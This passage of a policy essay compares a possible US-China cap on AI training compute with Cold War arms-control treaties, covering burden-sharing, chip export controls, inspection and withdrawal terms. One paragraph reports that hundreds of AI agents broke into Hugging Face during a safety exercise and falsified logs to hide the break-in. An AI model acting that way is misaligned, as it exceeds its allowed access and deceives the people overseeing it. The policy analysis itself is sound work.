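Beijing could object that an equal cap would preserve the American advantage. A cap on training runs would leave the American lead in chips untouched, and a high cap on chips would permit a Chinese buildup that American export controls would prevent. In the nuclear talks, China has cited its smaller arsenal as a reason for others to reduce first, and it could make the same argument about computing.

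Officials in Washington would object that a low cap gives up the American lead. Bessent wants that lead for security, but some people who would prefer slower development want it too. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said he would like more time before AI became as capable as people, but he thought an enforceable agreement for both countries to slow down would be very hard to reach. If the United States simply stopped selling chips to China, he said, the pace would be up to him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could agree on it.

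Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about governments. If export controls and very strong security around model weights kept the United States ahead, it could, at least for a while, regulate its own companies without worrying that someone else would build the most dangerous systems first.

This plan's weakness is that it would gain little time. American companies lead by about seven months, so they could stop for at most that long before Chinese developers caught up, assuming the Chinese kept going at the same speed. Chinese progress might slow without new American models to learn from, and tighter controls could widen the gap. But the companies could use up their lead only once. A slowdown lasting years would need China to take part, which is the best American argument for an agreement.

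Other company leaders worried about AI have described the problem without mentioning China. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reported that he asked researchers to leave the "default path". If he is right about control, a lead of a few months is worth much less than Bessent supposes, because the leading country would lose control of its own systems first.

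A cap on new training can also fail to prevent the harm that worries people. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Because those models already existed, companies under such a cap could still use them and connect hundreds of agents to one another.

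### Where the comparison with SALT breaks down

The Soviet Union became willing to negotiate limits only as it caught up in missile launchers. China today looks more like the Soviet Union of the early 1960s in computing power, but its best models are much nearer to parity in quality. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A country that believes this has good reason to keep trying to catch up.

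The American position has changed even more. A ceiling on launchers barely constrained the United States, because it had already stopped adding them. American companies are now buying AI chips as fast as they can. The ceiling agreed at Vladivostok was higher than what one side planned to build and only slightly lower than what the other planned. A compute cap set that way would be easy to agree on but wouldn't slow anyone down.

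Kissinger defended the higher limits given to the Soviet Union in 1972 partly by citing how fast it was building submarines. In AI, the United States is now the one building faster. By his reasoning, it would be entitled to the higher limit, and accepting an equal one would be a large concession to China.

The Soviet Union built its own missiles and did not need American parts to reach the limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles. China still wants foreign chips and chip-making equipment, so the United States can influence how much of an equal allowance China would use. SALT negotiators never had to decide whether a ceiling included a right to buy the weapons it allowed.

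The politics of Cold War arms control carries over best to AI. A president who signed an AI agreement would still face senators who could compare the two countries' limits, and critics could still attack a formally equal treaty for what it left out. These pressures make equal numbers attractive, but they don't make either government want a limit.

### Other ways to divide the burden

| Design | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China |
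|---|---|---|
| Freeze computing power at current levels | Planned growth | The chance to catch up |
| Cut to one low limit on chips | Most of its chips | Few or none of its chips |
| Equal training cap with eased export controls | Its lead in new models and its control over chip sales | Freedom to train larger models |
| Equal inspection duties | Companies' secrecy | Secrecy about its chips and their origin |
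| Mostly one-directional limits | Whatever it pays China to accept them | Most of the restrictions and inspections |

A freeze would probably suit Washington better than any other limit on chips, since the United States would keep a large lead. Beijing would have little reason to accept a permanent freeze. It might consider a short one if the two governments agreed at the start on a date for more equal limits, as in the staggered ceilings that Kissinger offered Brezhnev in 1974. Even then, American companies would have to leave new data centres empty during the negotiations.

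The INF and CFE treaties are precedents for cuts to a common limit, and in both the Soviet Union gave up far more than the other side. In return, Gorbachev got American missiles removed from Europe under the INF treaty. China has no comparable stock of chips to give up, so it would have to offer the United States something else.

One possibility is rare earths and other critical minerals. InfoCom reports that the two governments are still working on American concerns about shortages. Another is restraint over dangerous models. Bessent complains about Chinese models that attackers use, and Gulf News reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. A Chinese promise not to publish the weights of such models would be worth something to Washington, but probably not several million chips.

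Under one possible deal, China would accept a ceiling on training, and the United States would let it buy more chips for running models within that ceiling. This is closer to what Chinese officials have asked for. The two governments also have a convenient place to discuss it, since their AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations.

The bargain has become harder since the summer. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects further restrictions on chip sales and thinks Congress will probably pass several bills on them in the coming months, according to Fakti's *Expert*. Congress could then block the American half of the exchange even if a president wanted it. Washington would also have to offer something better than Nvidia's H200s, the best chips China can get under licence. Bessent says China is buying few of them as it tries to build its own supply. Alibaba says it is training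 its next flagship model on chips of its own design, and the United States will have less to trade the longer Chinese companies do without American chips.

Easing export controls would make cheating easier to hide unless inspectors could track the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls help verification by keeping AI computing in fewer countries, so that fewer governments' cooperation matters. Any larger sales to China would therefore need conditions, such as delivery only to data centres that inspectors could visit. China would then be both dependent on an American supplier and open to inspection, and Chinese officials might call this another technological barrier.

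The governments could instead begin with equal duties of inspection and reporting, and negotiate numerical limits later. Abiri, in Caixin, suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. The two countries would not have to agree on a ratio between them to set such a duty. Both could require the same tests, report the same kinds of incident and admit the same number of inspectors.

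The burden would still fall unevenly. The United States has more large data centres and more of the best models, so its companies would have more secrets at risk. China would have to declare chips that reached it illegally. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips in them. A full Chinese declaration could expose how they did it and help Washington stop them. Beijing might therefore prefer to leave those chips out, which would make the first exchange of figures false. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would help, though it would meet some political opposition in Washington.

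If the American lead grew much larger, an agreement could place most of the limits and inspections on China. In return, the United States would promise China a share of the benefits, access to safe models, or some assurance about how it would use its own models. This could be enough to stop a dangerous race if only one country were able to build the most capable systems. But China would have more reason to refuse this offer than any other, because it would be accepting a lower rank in writing and depending on American promises it could not enforce. The Chinese government calls the rental rules an attempt to suppress its industry, so it would be unlikely to accept stricter ones voluntarily.

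### How the limits would end

Negotiators would also have to decide when to lift the limits, which matters more for AI than it did for missiles because most advocates of a cap see it as a way to gain time. Finke looked at treaties including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the ABM Treaty, and found that none specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly covered what happened if a country wanted to leave.

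He imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps as the danger falls. He thinks the rule for raising the cap should track the real risk, let both sides verify that someone has met it, leave each country some freedom to withdraw, and have a precedent in earlier treaties. He ranks tracking the risk first and precedent last.

The more accurately a condition for ending the limits tracks the risk from AI, the harder it tends to be to verify. A fixed date is clear, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the time preparing to rush ahead afterward. A council of experts could judge the risk directly, but it might disagree with the governments, for instance by worrying about human extinction when a government cared more about unemployment. The governments would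 also resent having to wait for its approval.

Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and an organisation set up at the start would use that time to write the conditions for going further. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. The proposal resembles the Interim Agreement, which gave negotiators five years to settle what they could not settle in 1972. It has the same weakness, because the two sides can sign while hoping for different outcomes after it expires.

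He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. He considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period could fall behind before they were free to respond. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods. The ABM Treaty required six months, and the United States used that clause to leave it in 2002.

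Finke is mainly concerned with a newcomer, but the same clause would affect the balance between the United States and China. In the earlier example, the two countries have 8 million and 1 million H100-equivalents, and each puts a tenth of its chips into its largest training run. Under a cap on training runs, both would keep their chips. If the agreement collapsed, the leader could repeat the follower's largest run in 12.5 days, compared with 100 days for the follower. A cap on chips would reduce this advantage at first, but the United States could restock much faster because Nvidia makes far more computing power than Huawei. Under either cap, the leader would lose less than the follower by leaving the agreement, and could use the threat of leaving to get its way on other questions.

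Finke assumes the United States stays about seven months ahead. He thinks a larger lead would let the members choose an accurate rule over one that is easy to verify, provided the leading country cares most about reducing the risk. Bessent's and Trump's statements make that last condition doubtful. A government that wanted above all to stay ahead would prefer a rule it could satisfy quickly.

Raising an equal ceiling in steps would again create rights that only one side can use. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP and rises tenfold each time. The follower's largest run, on 100,000 of its million chips, is about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. It could use the full limit at each step up to 10^26, but only a third of a 10^27 limit unless it took chips away from other work. The leader, using the same share of its chips, could reach all of it. Beijing would therefore have reason to hold the ceiling at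 10^26 until it could make or buy more chips, even if the experts had decided that the next step was safe.
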